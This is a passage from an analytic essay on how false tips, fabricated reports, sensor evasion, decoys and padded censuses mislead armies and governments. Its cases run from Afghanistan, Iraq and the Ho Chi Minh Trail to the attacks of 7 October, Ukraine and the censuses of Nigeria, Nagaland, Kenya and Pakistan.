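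In May 2009 Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported a trade in false tips in Afghanistan. A provincial governor told him, in a passage quoted by Porter, that people in the province "made a business acting as intermediaries", taking money from individuals with grudges and passing false tips to international forces. Numerous government officials told Alston that false tips had often led to night raids in which innocent civilians died. A village elder in Nuristan said a district government had used the same method against its local opponents.

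Alston's report is good evidence that Afghan officials knew of false tips in several places. It does not measure how common the tips were, and officials who worked with foreign troops had their own reasons to blame a raid on a lying informant. A senior official who replied to Alston did not deny that feuds drove many identifications, but called them "part and parcel" of the conflict between the Taliban and the government.

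In Afghanistan, as in Vietnam, a false accusation could turn a man into an insurgent. *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm* (Kolenda, Reid and colleagues, 2016) describes a famous veteran of the war against the Soviets who at first strongly supported the American presence in his district. His rivals fed US forces false intelligence about him, the troops hunted him, and he started a deadly insurrection. Christopher Kolenda commanded the American unit that fought it in 2007. The man's group stopped fighting about six months after local elders intervened, and he eventually made peace with the government. Kolenda writes that such manipulation was widespread, based on experience and interviews rather than a count.

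During the Vietnam War, the Phoenix programme kept blacklists of suspected members of the Vietcong's civilian organisation, which South Vietnamese officials helped to compile. Critics accused some of these officials of adding personal enemies or demanding bribes to leave people off. Officials also had quotas to meet, which gave them less reason to question a doubtful name. A frightened villager could also direct a team looking for a suspect to the wrong house. Vincent Okamoto, an American officer who worked with the programme in 1968, told the historian Christian Appy that a team would seize a villager, make him point out a suspect's house, then return at night and kill whoever answered the door.

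An ally can also mislead by leaving something out. In May 2010 a US missile strike in Yemen killed Jabir al-Shabwani, the deputy governor of Marib province, who had gone to meet members of al-Qaeda as a mediator. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2011 that some American officials suspected the Yemeni government of deliberately not telling them he would be there, because he had fallen out with the president's family. Nobody has publicly proved this, but if it is true, the Yemenis could have misled the US without saying anything false about the militants.

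Two Somali cases are equally disputed. In September 2016 a US strike near the town of Galkayo killed fighters from the forces of the Galmudug region. The US military at first described them as members of the Islamist group al-Shabaab, but later accepted that it had hit a local militia. Galmudug officials said the rival region of Puntland had misled the Americans. In August 2017 Somali troops with American support raided a farm at Bariire and killed ten people. Local people said the dead were civilians and a rival clan had supplied false information, but the US military concluded that all ten were armed enemies.

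In September 2016, a US airstrike outside Tarin Kot, Afghanistan, killed seven policemen. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Anatomy of a US airstrike* reports that Abdul Raziq, a powerful police general from Kandahar, had called it in. Raziq said the men were firing at traffic. He also said he had checked several times with people working for Rahimullah Khan, the strongman in charge of the highway, and that they denied having any police there. Rahimullah said his men wore uniforms and their posts flew Afghan flags. One strongman may have used the Americans against the other, but the battle was chaotic enough that the strike could have been an honest mistake. Even if Raziq did check, the answer would not have settled whether the men were police, because it came from people working for a man he distrusted.

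### Fabricators and echoes

Someone with a grudge usually wants one particular person dead or in prison, but a fabricator has to keep producing reports or his handler will lose interest. He learns from the handler's questions what the handler hopes to hear. He can deliver every week, though an honest source might have nothing to report for months.

Early in the Cold War, Western intelligence agencies badly wanted information about the Soviet Union and had few agents there. Émigrés from Eastern Europe set up what the CIA called "paper mills", which turned newspaper articles, refugees' gossip and invention into reports from supposed secret networks. Some did it for money, and others also wanted to promote a political cause. They sold the same material to several agencies, so American officers could find that an allied service had a report much like their own and take this as confirmation.

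Analysts can become far too confident if they count one man's story as several independent reports. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that a factory makes weapons, which is odds of 1 to 9. A moderately reliable source would report weapons 80 percent of the time if they were there and 20 percent of the time if they were not, so one report multiplies the odds by four. The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 percent. Three reports from sources with independent errors would multiply the odds by 64 and raise the probability to about 88 percent. But if all three reports repeat one man's story, the second and third add no evidence, and the correct figure is still 31 percent.

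Something similar happened before the invasion of Iraq. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports based on it. American analysts had very little opportunity to question him. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that several sources had reported the laboratories.

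A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that nearly all the intelligence about the mobile laboratories had come from Curveball. One of the other sources was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified as a fabricator, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it. Satellite pictures had also shown a wall where Curveball said trucks drove through a site, but analysts explained it away. In 2011, Curveball told the *Guardian* that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

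Software that counted reports would have found almost 100 in agreement. It could have warned the analysts only if each report had recorded who originally supplied the information, and agencies often hide that from one another to protect their sources. Sensor evidence may not be enough to expose a lie either, since the analysts believed the fabricator even though satellite pictures contradicted him.

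### Mistakes without a known liar

American forces have also killed the wrong people without any known deception. On 2 September 2010, an airstrike in the Afghan province of Takhar killed a group of men campaigning in a parliamentary election. emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011) quotes at length from an investigation by Kate Clark, who interviewed survivors and officers of the special forces unit responsible.

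The unit had learned from a detainee about his relative Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of Takhar. Analysts mapped the phones connected with Amin and came to believe that he had taken over a SIM card from someone he used to call in Kabul and was now using the name Zabet Amanullah. Insurgents do swap phones to avoid tracking, but Amanullah was a real person, a prominent local figure who had once worked for human rights and had survived three spells of imprisonment and torture. Amin later told a researcher that he and Amanullah had spoken by phone two days before the strike.

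Nobody in the unit had looked into Amanullah's life. When Clark asked about him, the officers said they were tracking telephones, not a name, and that the technical evidence was irrefutable. The phone data may have been accurate, but the unit was wrong about whose phone it was. As at Azizabad, a few questions to people who knew the target could have saved him. The military still maintained that it had killed the Taliban official.

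A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine members of his family, after drone operators had watched him for eight hours. According to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*, US forces were expecting an attack on the airport and looking for a white Toyota Corolla, perhaps the most common car in the country. They never found the one they wanted and followed Ahmadi's instead. They also found it suspicious when he picked up a laptop bag. The Air Force's inspector general blamed "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns". He did not disclose the intelligence that first drew attention to Ahmadi, so a false tip remains possible, but there is no evidence of one.

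*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) examined 1,311 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. Confirmation bias, the habit of interpreting new information as support for what one already believes, appears repeatedly in these assessments. In one case, men on motorcycles seemed to be riding "in formation" before an attack, but they were just men on motorcycles. In another, the "unknown heavy object" that a man appeared to drag into an Islamic State position was a child, who died in the strike.

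Better lie detection would not have helped in cases where the operators misread what they saw. But it's impossible to tell from the files how often a false tip had led the military to send the drone. Khan found that military officials had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two of the cases, so they rarely spoke to the people most likely to know about a feud.

### What good tips can achieve

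Accounts of failed raids leave out the tips that led soldiers to a bomb before it exploded. Successful tips may never become public, partly because publicity could get the informer killed.

The best-known statistical evidence that tips help comes from Iraq, where the mobile phone network expanded rapidly after the 2003 invasion. In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015), the political scientists Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann compared insurgent violence before and after new phone towers began operating. Attacks fell as coverage expanded, both in whole districts and in the areas around individual towers. One explanation is that phones let villagers report bombs without being seen talking to soldiers, which reduces the fear of retaliation that keeps people silent in Kalyvas's model.

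Phones also let the authorities locate insurgents and listen to their calls, so the fall in violence can't all be credited to tips. In Africa, by contrast, Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach found in 2013 that phone coverage was associated with more organised violence, perhaps because it helped armed groups to coordinate. Still, the Iraqi result is hard to explain if nearly all the information from phones was worthless.

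Mistaken attacks may also reduce the number of good tips. Andrew Shaver and Jacob Shapiro studied records of tips to coalition forces in Iraq and found that people gave fewer after the coalition killed civilians and more after insurgents did. A single false report that leads to an airstrike could therefore discourage true reports from people who had no part in the original quarrel.

One American soldier in Iraq estimated that only about one tip in a hundred worked out. This was his impression, and nobody checked it against a log of tips and results. He did not define "worked out", which might mean that the soldiers captured somebody, found a weapon or learned something useful. His unit may also have received unusually bad tips, or been unusually slow to act on them. Even an accurate count of failures would combine malicious, mistaken and stale reports.

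If the estimate were correct, tips could still be useful. Suppose a town has 20,000 houses and ten of them hold a wanted man. Soldiers who search at random will find a wanted man in one of every 2,000 houses. If they follow tips and one in a hundred is correct, they will find one in every 100 houses, which is 20 times better, but they will also search 99 wrong houses for each right one. A Marine sergeant in Khost told the Christian Science Monitor, "If it's a bad tip, you apologize for the inconvenience." Householders may consider a mistaken search more serious than that, and an army that bombed the houses instead of searching them would destroy 99 wrong ones for each wanted man.

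## Whether people can hide from sensors or mislead them

An army may prefer sensors if it suspects that its informers lie to settle personal disputes, such as those over land. But the people under surveillance can also affect what a sensor records. They can hide, so that the sensor picks up no signal from them. They can confuse whoever reads the sensor by producing so many signals that nobody can pick out the real one, or deceive the reader with a false signal that looks real.

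Suppose a smuggler has to get a truck past a row of microphones at night. He can hide by taking a longer road that has no microphones, which uses more fuel and adds several hours. He can confuse the listeners by sending nine empty trucks along with the loaded one, if he can afford nine more trucks and drivers. Or he can deceive them by playing a recording of a truck on one road while he drives down another. The recording is cheap, but he has to know where the microphones are and what the listeners expect to hear, and he may not find out that he was wrong about either until the police stop him.

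### The Ho Chi Minh Trail

When Westmoreland predicted in 1969 that sensors would soon find enemy forces almost instantly, the US Air Force was already trying to do this in Laos. North Vietnam supplied its troops in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a web of roads through the Laotian jungle. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* describes the surveillance system of that name, which began operating in late 1967. Sensors on the ground sent signals to aircraft, which relayed them to a surveillance centre.

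Aircraft dropped the sensors along known roads in strings of five or six, so that at least three in each string would survive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). Most picked up sounds or ground vibrations. Their signals were too weak to reach the centre in Thailand, so relay aircraft circled near the trail day and night. At the centre, two of the most powerful IBM computers then available held maps of the trail and the position of every sensor.

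The order in which a string of sensors went off showed a convoy's direction, and the time between signals showed its speed. If trucks took four minutes to get from one sensor to another a kilometre away, they were travelling at 15 kilometres an hour and would reach a bend five kilometres further on in 20 minutes. Strike aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes. They used weapons that covered a wide area, because the sensors could not locate each truck exactly.

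Thunder, rain and frogs, as well as trucks, set off the sensors that the US Air Force placed along the Ho Chi Minh Trail. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, reports that lightning sometimes set off a later model designed to detect petrol engines. Modern software could probably tell frogs from trucks better than analysts could in 1968, but it could not detect trucks on roads without sensors. North Vietnamese crews were adding a mile or two of road every day, even when the bombing was heaviest.

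The Air Force claimed enormous success against the trucks, though most other American officials did not take its totals seriously. Two discounts were in use at the time:

| Dry season | Trucks claimed destroyed or damaged | After a 30% discount | After a 75% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

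Senate staff reported that officials, including Air Force officers, used the 30 percent discount as a rule of thumb. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency cut the claims by 75 percent, using a formula that Air & Space Forces Magazine calls arbitrary. Neither discount came from counting wrecks. The claims also don't show how many of the trucks the sensors had found, because aircrews found many on their own.

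The Air Force tried to count wrecks. During the 1969–70 dry season, two reconnaissance aircraft flew early each morning to photograph places where crews had reported hitting trucks. In the first six weeks, Nalty writes, the photographs confirmed 7 of 103 reported kills. The Air Force left its totals unchanged. The 96 unconfirmed reports were not necessarily false. Some crews may have given the wrong position, and bad weather sometimes delayed the flights for a day or more, which gave the North Vietnamese time to drag wrecks into the jungle. An empty road could mean that they had hidden a wreck or that there had never been one.

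The historian Eduard Mark later defended the claims, arguing that they roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported. But according to Nalty's figures, North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, while the Air Force claimed about 10,000 in the 1969–70 season alone. Trucks that were repaired and then damaged again may explain part of the difference.

There is good evidence that the North Vietnamese hid. By January 1973, trucks could drive the whole trail under a canopy of vines, fresh branches and potted plants, coming out only to cross streams. Some bridges were under water. Convoys also ran shortly before dark, after the daytime patrols had left and before the American gunships, which needed darkness for protection, could safely arrive. Anti-aircraft fire made it dangerous to replace sensors when their batteries ran out. It brought down two aircraft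 dropping sensors in the 1970–71 season, and in February 1971 the Air Force temporarily stopped dropping them near two of the main mountain passes.

The evidence of deception is weaker. A North Vietnamese general, Dinh Duc Thieu, said his side believed it could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run. Nalty writes that once soldiers knew roughly where the sensors were, they could destroy, avoid or deceive them, "perhaps" by playing a recording of truck noises. An American tape of a work crew chopping down a tree to get at a sensor supports the claim that soldiers removed sensors.

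Other stories are harder to confirm. Air & Space Forces Magazine repeats, without giving a source, a claim that soldiers tried to fool the sensors by hanging up buckets of urine and herding animals along the roads. Animals might have set off a vibration sensor, but urine could have fooled only the chemical "people sniffers", and most of the trail's sensors detected sound or vibration. The Ho Chi Minh Trail, a history website, mentions claims that soldiers moved the sensors or drove trucks in circles around them to suggest a large convoy, but says these claims are not verified.

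Hiding is enough to explain the worst failure of the Igloo White sensor system. In March 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery that the Air Force had largely missed. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, told his commander that the sensors were not at fault but had covered only the known roads. *Project CHECO Southeast Asia Report. Igloo White July 1968* (Caine, 1970), an earlier official report, had found the system satisfactory for monitoring enemy supply lines. Both assessments could be right, since a system can work well on the roads it covers and still miss an army on others.

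Thomas Thayer, who had analysed the war for the US defence department, suggested that more than two-thirds of the supplies sent down the trail reached the battlefield. North Vietnam needed thousands of soldiers and labourers to repair and camouflage the roads, and the bombing killed many of them. The Americans spent $1.68 billion on surveillance equipment and about $200 million a year on running costs.

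### Phones and drones

Tracking a phone can be much more precise than listening for trucks, but it locates a device, which someone other than the target may be carrying. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* describes an American system that imitated a mobile phone mast to find particular SIM cards in Afghanistan. In 2014 a former drone operator told the same outlet that some Taliban leaders, who knew about the tracking, used as many as 16 SIM cards, and that fighters sometimes swapped cards. Using many cards confuses trackers, while swapping them deceives trackers about who is where. The operator also said that some targets, unaware of the tracking, lent their phones to friends or relatives, which could lead trackers to make the same mistake.

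Swapping SIM cards shifts the danger to whoever ends up with the card. It can also endanger people who haven't swapped cards, because it gives analysts a reason to explain away a mismatch, as American analysts did before the strike that killed Zabet Amanullah in Takhar.

Operation Haymaker was a US campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan in 2012 and 2013. According to documents obtained by The Intercept, a third of the people on the Americans' list of active targets in the district of Waygal had "good selectors", meaning phones that the Americans could target. The others may have given up their phones, or the Americans may not have worked out which phones were theirs. Over five months, airstrikes killed 155 people whom the military labelled enemies but hit only 19 of the campaign's intended targets. The published figures don't link this to swapped phones. Most of the others killed may have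 been standing near the target, since The Intercept's source said that commanders would strike a group of men if they thought the target was among them.

Militants also passed on advice about drones. In early 2013 a reporter in Timbuktu, Mali, found a photocopied list of 22 tips in a building that al-Qaeda's North African branch had abandoned when French troops advanced. *Al-Qaida tipsheet on avoiding drones found in Mali* (Callimachi, 2013) says that a jihadist forum had published the list two years earlier. Long War Journal's *How to avoid US drone attacks* (2013) says that a senior commander of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen wrote it. Much of the list was about hiding, such as camouflaging cars and keeping off the radio, but it also suggested using dummies to mislead drone operators.

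The list shows that al-Qaeda's branches shared what they had learned and that the fighters in Mali expected drones, but not that the advice worked. A Taliban prisoner quoted in the Haymaker documents said the group had "no way to defend against" drones. He may have told his interrogators what they wanted to hear, but a fighter with a reliable defence would have had little reason to be so afraid.

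### Hamas before 7 October 2023

Israel watched Gaza more closely than almost any other place in the world, but Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, still took it by surprise. On 7 October 2023, about 5,500 attackers crossed into Israel through 114 breaches in the border fence, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. They killed more than 1,200 people. Israel's army and its domestic security service, the Shin Bet, published summaries of their inquiries in early 2025.

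Both had collected important and accurate information. In 2022 military intelligence obtained a Hamas plan for a large-scale attack, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall". The *New York Times* reported in November 2023 that the plan was about 40 pages long, and that an Israeli analyst had warned in July 2023 that a Hamas training exercise closely matched it. Officers dismissed the plan as unrealistic. Ynetnews reported that Herzi Halevi, who had run military intelligence and commanded the army from January 2023, first heard of the plan two weeks after the war began.

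Hamas could leave some of its preparations visible because it misled Israel about their purpose. It stayed out of Israel's fighting with Islamic Jihad, a smaller Palestinian group, in August 2022 and May 2023, and it appeared eager for more Gazans to get permits to work in Israel. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) quotes the army's summary, which says officers already assumed that Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war" and that Hamas "systematically employed deception tactics" to reinforce this belief. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) reports that officers also thought better living conditions in Gaza would reduce Hamas's motive to fight.

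Israel partly misled itself. The army thought the 2021 war had deterred Hamas, but DW reports that Hamas felt encouraged because it had won support in the region without facing a major ground invasion. An army investigating itself may also prefer to stress how cunning its enemy was. DW cites a poll in which only 6 percent of Israelis thought the military inquiry was enough.

On the night before Hamas invaded, the Shin Bet noticed that people in Gaza had activated a number of Israeli SIM cards. Agents dismissed the sign because a similar number had been activated at the same time the year before, according to Michigan Public (2025). That comparison was reasonable if the previous autumn was normal, but Ynetnews reports that Hamas had first planned to invade during the Jewish High Holidays in 2022 and then postponed the attack. The earlier activations may therefore have been preparations for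 the same invasion, although these accounts don't establish that. If they were, software that looked for departures from the usual pattern would have made the same mistake, because its baseline would have included those preparations.

The Shin Bet's chief briefed his deputies at 4:30 that morning, and a small force went south, but it was far too weak. Even officers who knew about the deception could be misled by it. Major General Yaron Finkelman, who headed the army's southern command, had warned about Hamas's deception tactics. But at three that morning, according to Ynetnews, he repeated two of the mistaken assumptions himself in a phone call about Hamas's raised alert level.

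The phone data and the captured plan were accurate, but the analysts lacked reliable knowledge of what Hamas's leaders intended. More sensors might have given the analysts more signs to explain away. Izso and Tawfeeq report in *Investigation highlights Israeli intelligence failures in lead-up to Hamas’ October 7 attack* that an army inquiry found gaps in the military's understanding of Hamas's goals and decision-making.

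Secrecy had disadvantages for Hamas. Supporters criticised it for standing aside while Islamic Jihad fought. It also limited how many people knew the date, and it reportedly did not tell its Lebanese ally Hezbollah, which was therefore not ready to attack from the north that morning. Zitun explains in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, believed success depended on total surprise, so he probably thought the loss of coordination was worth it.

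### What adaptation costs

Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, lived for years in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad without a phone or an internet connection. American eavesdroppers could not hear him, but he had to run his organisation through couriers, so an exchange that would have taken minutes by phone could take weeks. American analysts eventually followed one of the couriers to the house. The lack of a phone line, which had protected him from eavesdropping, then made them suspicious because the house was so large and expensive.

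Militants who suspect that a spy, rather than a phone, gave them away may turn on the people around them. Al-Qaeda and its allies in Pakistan's tribal areas killed people they accused of guiding drones. The Haymaker documents report that people in some Afghan valleys were getting tired of al-Qaeda's efforts to find spies. Killing an innocent man could also give his family a reason to inform on the group.

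Replacing phones with another device can also be dangerous. In February 2024, Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, told members to give up their mobile phones because Israel could use them to find people. Hezbollah relied more heavily on pagers, which receive messages without revealing where the user is. But the group bought thousands of them from one source, and Israeli intelligence was behind it. A single act of sabotage could therefore affect all of them. On 17 September the pagers exploded across Lebanon, and Hezbollah's walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Lebanese authorities soon counted 37 dead, including children, and nearly 3,000 injured.

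Despite these cases, giving up phones may be the right choice, because a commander with a phone might have died sooner. But an authority that can't track its opponents still gains something if they become slower, more isolated and more suspicious of each other.

### Decoys in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested decoys on a much larger scale, since both armies constantly watch the front with drones. In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. A cruise missile costs far more than a wooden copy, and each one fired at a copy left Russia with one fewer to fire at real launchers.

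Russia sends cheap decoy drones, often with no warhead, alongside its attack drones, mainly so that Ukrainian crews waste ammunition or lose time deciding which to shoot at. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia was sending. On the night of 8–9 July 2025, Ukraine's air force counted 728 attack drones and decoys, a record at the time. It reported that it had shot down 296 and that another 415 had disappeared from tracking or been jammed. The 415 could include both harmless decoys and attack drones that jamming had sent off course, so the figures don't show how many of the 728 were dangerous.

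AI has made many of the armies' drones more accurate. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The main reason is that software can keep following a target after jamming cuts the pilot's connection. But the guidance helps a drone hit whatever object its pilot selects, so it also makes the drone more likely to hit a decoy selected by mistake.

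Software can also help to pick out the real targets, but the share of objects that are real affects how useful it is. Suppose an area contains ten real launchers and 40 decoys, and a program recognises 90 percent of the launchers but wrongly accepts 25 percent of the decoys. It marks nine launchers and ten decoys, so more than half of its targets are fake. This is much better than picking at random, since only a fifth of the objects are real, but an army that fired one missile at each marked target would still waste ten.

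An army can better tell decoys from real launchers by checking whether a launcher gives off heat, shows up on radar or ever moves. A decoy that passes one check may fail another. The other side can use decoys that imitate heat or radar reflections, but these take longer to build and cost more, so it will have fewer of them.

People can also try to make real equipment look like something else to software. Russian crews laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers, and in 2024 Schuyler Moore, a US military technology official, said the tyres made it hard for many image-recognition programs to identify the aircraft. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian airbases with 117 small drones it had smuggled into the country, and footage showed drones reaching aircraft that had tyres on their wings. Human pilots were steering the drones remotely, with software as a backup, and a person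 can easily recognise a bomber with tyres on it. Ukraine's security service said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and about ten of those destroyed.

Most people living under surveillance have far fewer resources than these armies. An army can build hundreds of decoys, test them against its own drones and replace the ones it loses. North Vietnam had thousands of labourers and hundreds of anti-aircraft guns, and Hamas had its own tunnels and ran a government. A shopkeeper who wants to avoid tracking can leave his phone at home, but he may need it to take payments or hear from his children's school. He also has no way to test whether his precautions work.

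Precautions can make a civilian look suspicious. Lavender, the Israeli military's AI targeting system, may have rated families in Gaza as more suspicious because they changed phones after fleeing. Armies at war expect their opponents to hide, but a civilian who hides may stand out because very few others on his street do. In 2019 Human Rights Watch examined a police app used in Xinjiang and found that the authorities there considered it suspicious to use a phone registered to somebody else or to avoid the front door too often.

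## Whether people can falsify censuses and biometric registers

People who leave their phones at home to avoid tracking still get visits from census takers. A census taker usually writes down how many people the householder says live there, without asking to see them all.

Families pad other registers to get extra rations. A high census count can bring those too, along with more parliamentary seats and government money for the region. The Pakistan Bureau of Statistics' *Post Enumeration Survey*, which checked the country's 2023 census, mentions hope of aid as a reason to report extra household members and fear of taxes as a reason to refuse to answer. People who fear conscription or arrest may also stay off the list. A family could list a daughter who has moved away and leave off a son of military age, which would make the household total correct but the list wrong about two people.

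### Nigeria and Nagaland

Nigerians have argued about their censuses since soon after independence in 1960. BusinessDay explains that population affects revenue sharing, seats in the legislature and federal appointments. In 1962, according to Nigeria's National Population Commission, preliminary figures gave the north 22.01 million people and the other three regions a combined 23.25 million. Southern politicians applauded the result and northern politicians rejected it. The prime minister cancelled the census after a long dispute about inflated figures. The 1963 recount found about 55.7 million Nigerians, 23 percent more than the 45.3 million counted little more than a year earlier, and restored the north's majority. A census in 1973 raised the north's share to 64 percent, and the government nullified it.

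Nigeria's 2006 census counted 140 million people, which implies believable growth of about 3 percent a year since 1991. But Quartz's *The story of how Nigeria's census figures became weaponized* points out that, implausibly, each state kept almost the same share of the national population over those fifteen years. Lagos's share should have grown, because the state attracts migrants from all over the country. The shares would have stayed the same if every state had padded its count by the same proportion, or if officials had calculated the new figures from the old ones.

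The Population Reference Bureau's *Objections Surface Over Nigerian Census Results* (2007) reported that Nigeria's 2006 census gave Kano, in the north, 9.4 million people and Lagos 9.0 million. The Lagos government said its own count had found about 17.5 million. Channels Television's *Court Cancels 2006 Census Results Of 14 Councils In Lagos* (2013) reported that a census tribunal nullified the results in 14 of the state's local government areas that year and ordered a recount. Nigeria has no count that all sides accept, so nobody can say how much padding there was or who did most of it.

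The evidence from Nagaland, a small state in north-east India, is clearer because its own government disowned a count that favoured it. The Census of India's *Decadal Variation in Population Since 1901* gives these figures:

| Census | Population of Nagaland | Change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1,209,546 | +56.1% |
| 2001 | 1,990,036 | +64.5% |
| 2011 | 1,978,502 | −0.6% |

The Hindu reports that hill districts in the Indian state of Nagaland expected to lose seats when the government redrew constituencies, so they inflated their populations in the 2001 census. Under the inflated figures, they would have lost only one seat. Some tribes inflated their numbers more successfully than others, and conflict and lawsuits followed.

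Agrawal and Kumar (2012) note in *Nagaland's Demographic Somersault* that the population then shrank without any war, famine or natural disaster. They tested the censuses from 1981 to 2011 for internal consistency and compared them with other surveys. A common consistency test is to follow one age group from census to census. If a census finds 10,000 children aged five to nine, the census ten years later should not find 15,000 people aged fifteen to nineteen unless thousands have moved in.

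Several things changed between the two counts. The state government rejected the 2001 figures in 2003 and later enlisted churches, tribal organisations and village councils to encourage honest answers, according to EastMojo's *What's at stake if Nagaland gets its census wrong again* (2026). Officials also warned people to expect follow-up surveys and a biometric count, India's home secretary said in remarks quoted by The Morung Express. But the hill districts had already lost their main motive for inflating their numbers in 2008, when the government put off redrawing the constituencies until after the first census following 2026. A 2009 sample survey found that their numbers had fallen. This suggests the motive mattered a great deal, though villagers also had less to gain from lying to a survey than to a census. The motive may now return, since India's next census is due in 2027.

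### How to spot an impossible count

Suppose a district reports 100,000 people in one census and 300,000 in the next, ten years later. If it grew at a steady annual rate r, then:

100,000 × (1 + r)¹⁰ = 300,000

A population that grows from 100,000 to 300,000 in ten years grows by about 11.6 percent a year, since the tenth root of 3 is about 1.116. Even countries with very high birth rates have only about 50 births a year per 1,000 people, or 5 percent. If nobody died, births at that rate would raise the population to about 163,000 in ten years. The other 137,000 people must either have moved in, have been missed by the first census, or not exist.

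A district's population can appear to grow between censuses because the first count was too low. If people hid from tax collectors during the first census and answered honestly in the second, their district could show the same growth as one that padded its numbers.

Satellite pictures can help decide between these explanations. If the district had 15,000 roofs at the first census and 16,000 at the second, the average number of people per roof would have risen from about seven to nearly nineteen. Old pictures are particularly useful because the villagers can't change how many houses were there when the pictures were taken.

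But to estimate population from roof counts, an analyst has to multiply by an average household size, which comes from a survey or from the census itself. If it comes from a padded census, the estimate will contain the same padding. A family of six that claims to have eight members inflates its size by a third without changing the roof count. Roof counts can also miss herders, who may have no permanent roof, and include empty houses. Satellite estimates can therefore expose a tripled population, but they can't settle a dispute over 20 or 30 percent, which may be enough to shift a legislative seat.

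Officials who suspect padding can also remove real people from the count. In Manipur, which borders Nagaland, the state government removed the entries for three subdivisions of Senapati district from the census because it suspected that people there had inflated them. Deccan Herald reports that a team from the national census office later found no inflation.

### Tablets in Kenya and Pakistan

A tablet can record where an enumerator stood and send the answers straight to a central server, so local officials have less chance to alter them than they would on paper forms. Two countries tried this after disputes over earlier counts.

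The population of Kenya's three north-eastern counties rose from 962,142 in 1999 to 2,310,757 in 2009, or 9.2 percent a year. The government decided that the 2009 figures were inflated and cut them by about 40 percent. The High Court of Kenya's *Sheikh & 24 others v Kenya National Bureau of Statistics* (2025) gives both versions, along with the results of the 2019 census, which used tablets:

| County | 2009, as counted | 2009, after the cut | 2019 |
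|---|---|---|---|
| Mandera | 1,025,756 | 618,966 | 867,457 |
| Wajir | 661,941 | 399,432 | 781,263 |
| Garissa | 623,060 | 375,968 | 841,353 |
| Total | 2,310,757 | 1,394,366 | 2,490,073 |

Local politicians sued over the 2019 results, saying enumerators had counted about 1.77 million people in Mandera, more than twice the published figure. In June 2020 the court ordered the statistics bureau to let experts examine the tablets and servers. When the court's deputy registrar arrived, officials gave him a one-page printout of the disputed figures. They had already reset the tablets, apparently after the court's order, although the bureau's director general gave conflicting dates.

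In January 2025 the judge quashed the results in 15 sub-counties and ordered a recount within a year. He also rejected the politicians' figures, because none of the elders and officials who had supposedly supplied them testified. According to Kenyans.co.ke, the bureau's head called the recount a "herculean" task, since a census takes four years to plan.

The judgment doesn't establish how many people live in the region. Neither version of the 2009 count fits easily with the 2019 results. Measured from the original 2009 figures, the three counties' population grew by less than 1 percent a year, although their fertility was among the highest in Kenya. Measured from the reduced figures, it grew by 6 percent a year, and Garissa's by 8.4 percent. Births alone could not produce such fast growth, and the bureau told the court that more people were leaving the region than arriving. The government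 may have cut the 2009 count too far, or the 2019 count may still have been padded. The tablets' logs might have shown whether anyone changed the numbers after the enumerators sent them, but only if someone independent had kept the logs. The bureau had also decided against resurveying a sample of households because of the cost.

For its 2023 census, the Pakistan Bureau of Statistics used 126,000 tablets, mapped every building and followed the count live on dashboards. That July it ran a survey to check the results, sending experienced enumerators to recount 2,500 blocks, usually of 200 to 250 houses each, that they had not counted before. The estimated net error was 4 percent for the country and 33 percent for Balochistan, the poorest province (95 percent confidence interval: 19 to 48 percent). These appear to be overcounts, because the bureau then lowered its totals, although the formula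 printed in its report would make them undercounts. The Friday Times' *Sindh And Balochistan Discontent With 2023 Census Results* reports that Sindh province's count fell from 57.5 million people in May to 55.69 million in August.

The final figures put Balochistan's growth since 2017 at 3.2 percent a year. If the bureau removed a third of the people originally counted there, the first count implied growth of about 10 percent a year. Tablets and live monitoring did not prevent this large error. A tablet can confirm that an enumerator reached the right house, but not how many children live there. The bureau does not estimate how much of the error was deliberate, and it also blames careless enumerators and confusion over the rules.

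Live results could even encourage padding. The bureau published running totals during the count, and Lok Sujag's *Punjab to Lose 8 National Assembly Seats* used them to work out which provinces were about to gain or lose seats. A local politician could see that their province was falling behind while there was still time to add people. The Friday Times quotes an analyst who alleged that 1.2 million people had been added in Karachi to satisfy an ethnic party, but gives no proof.

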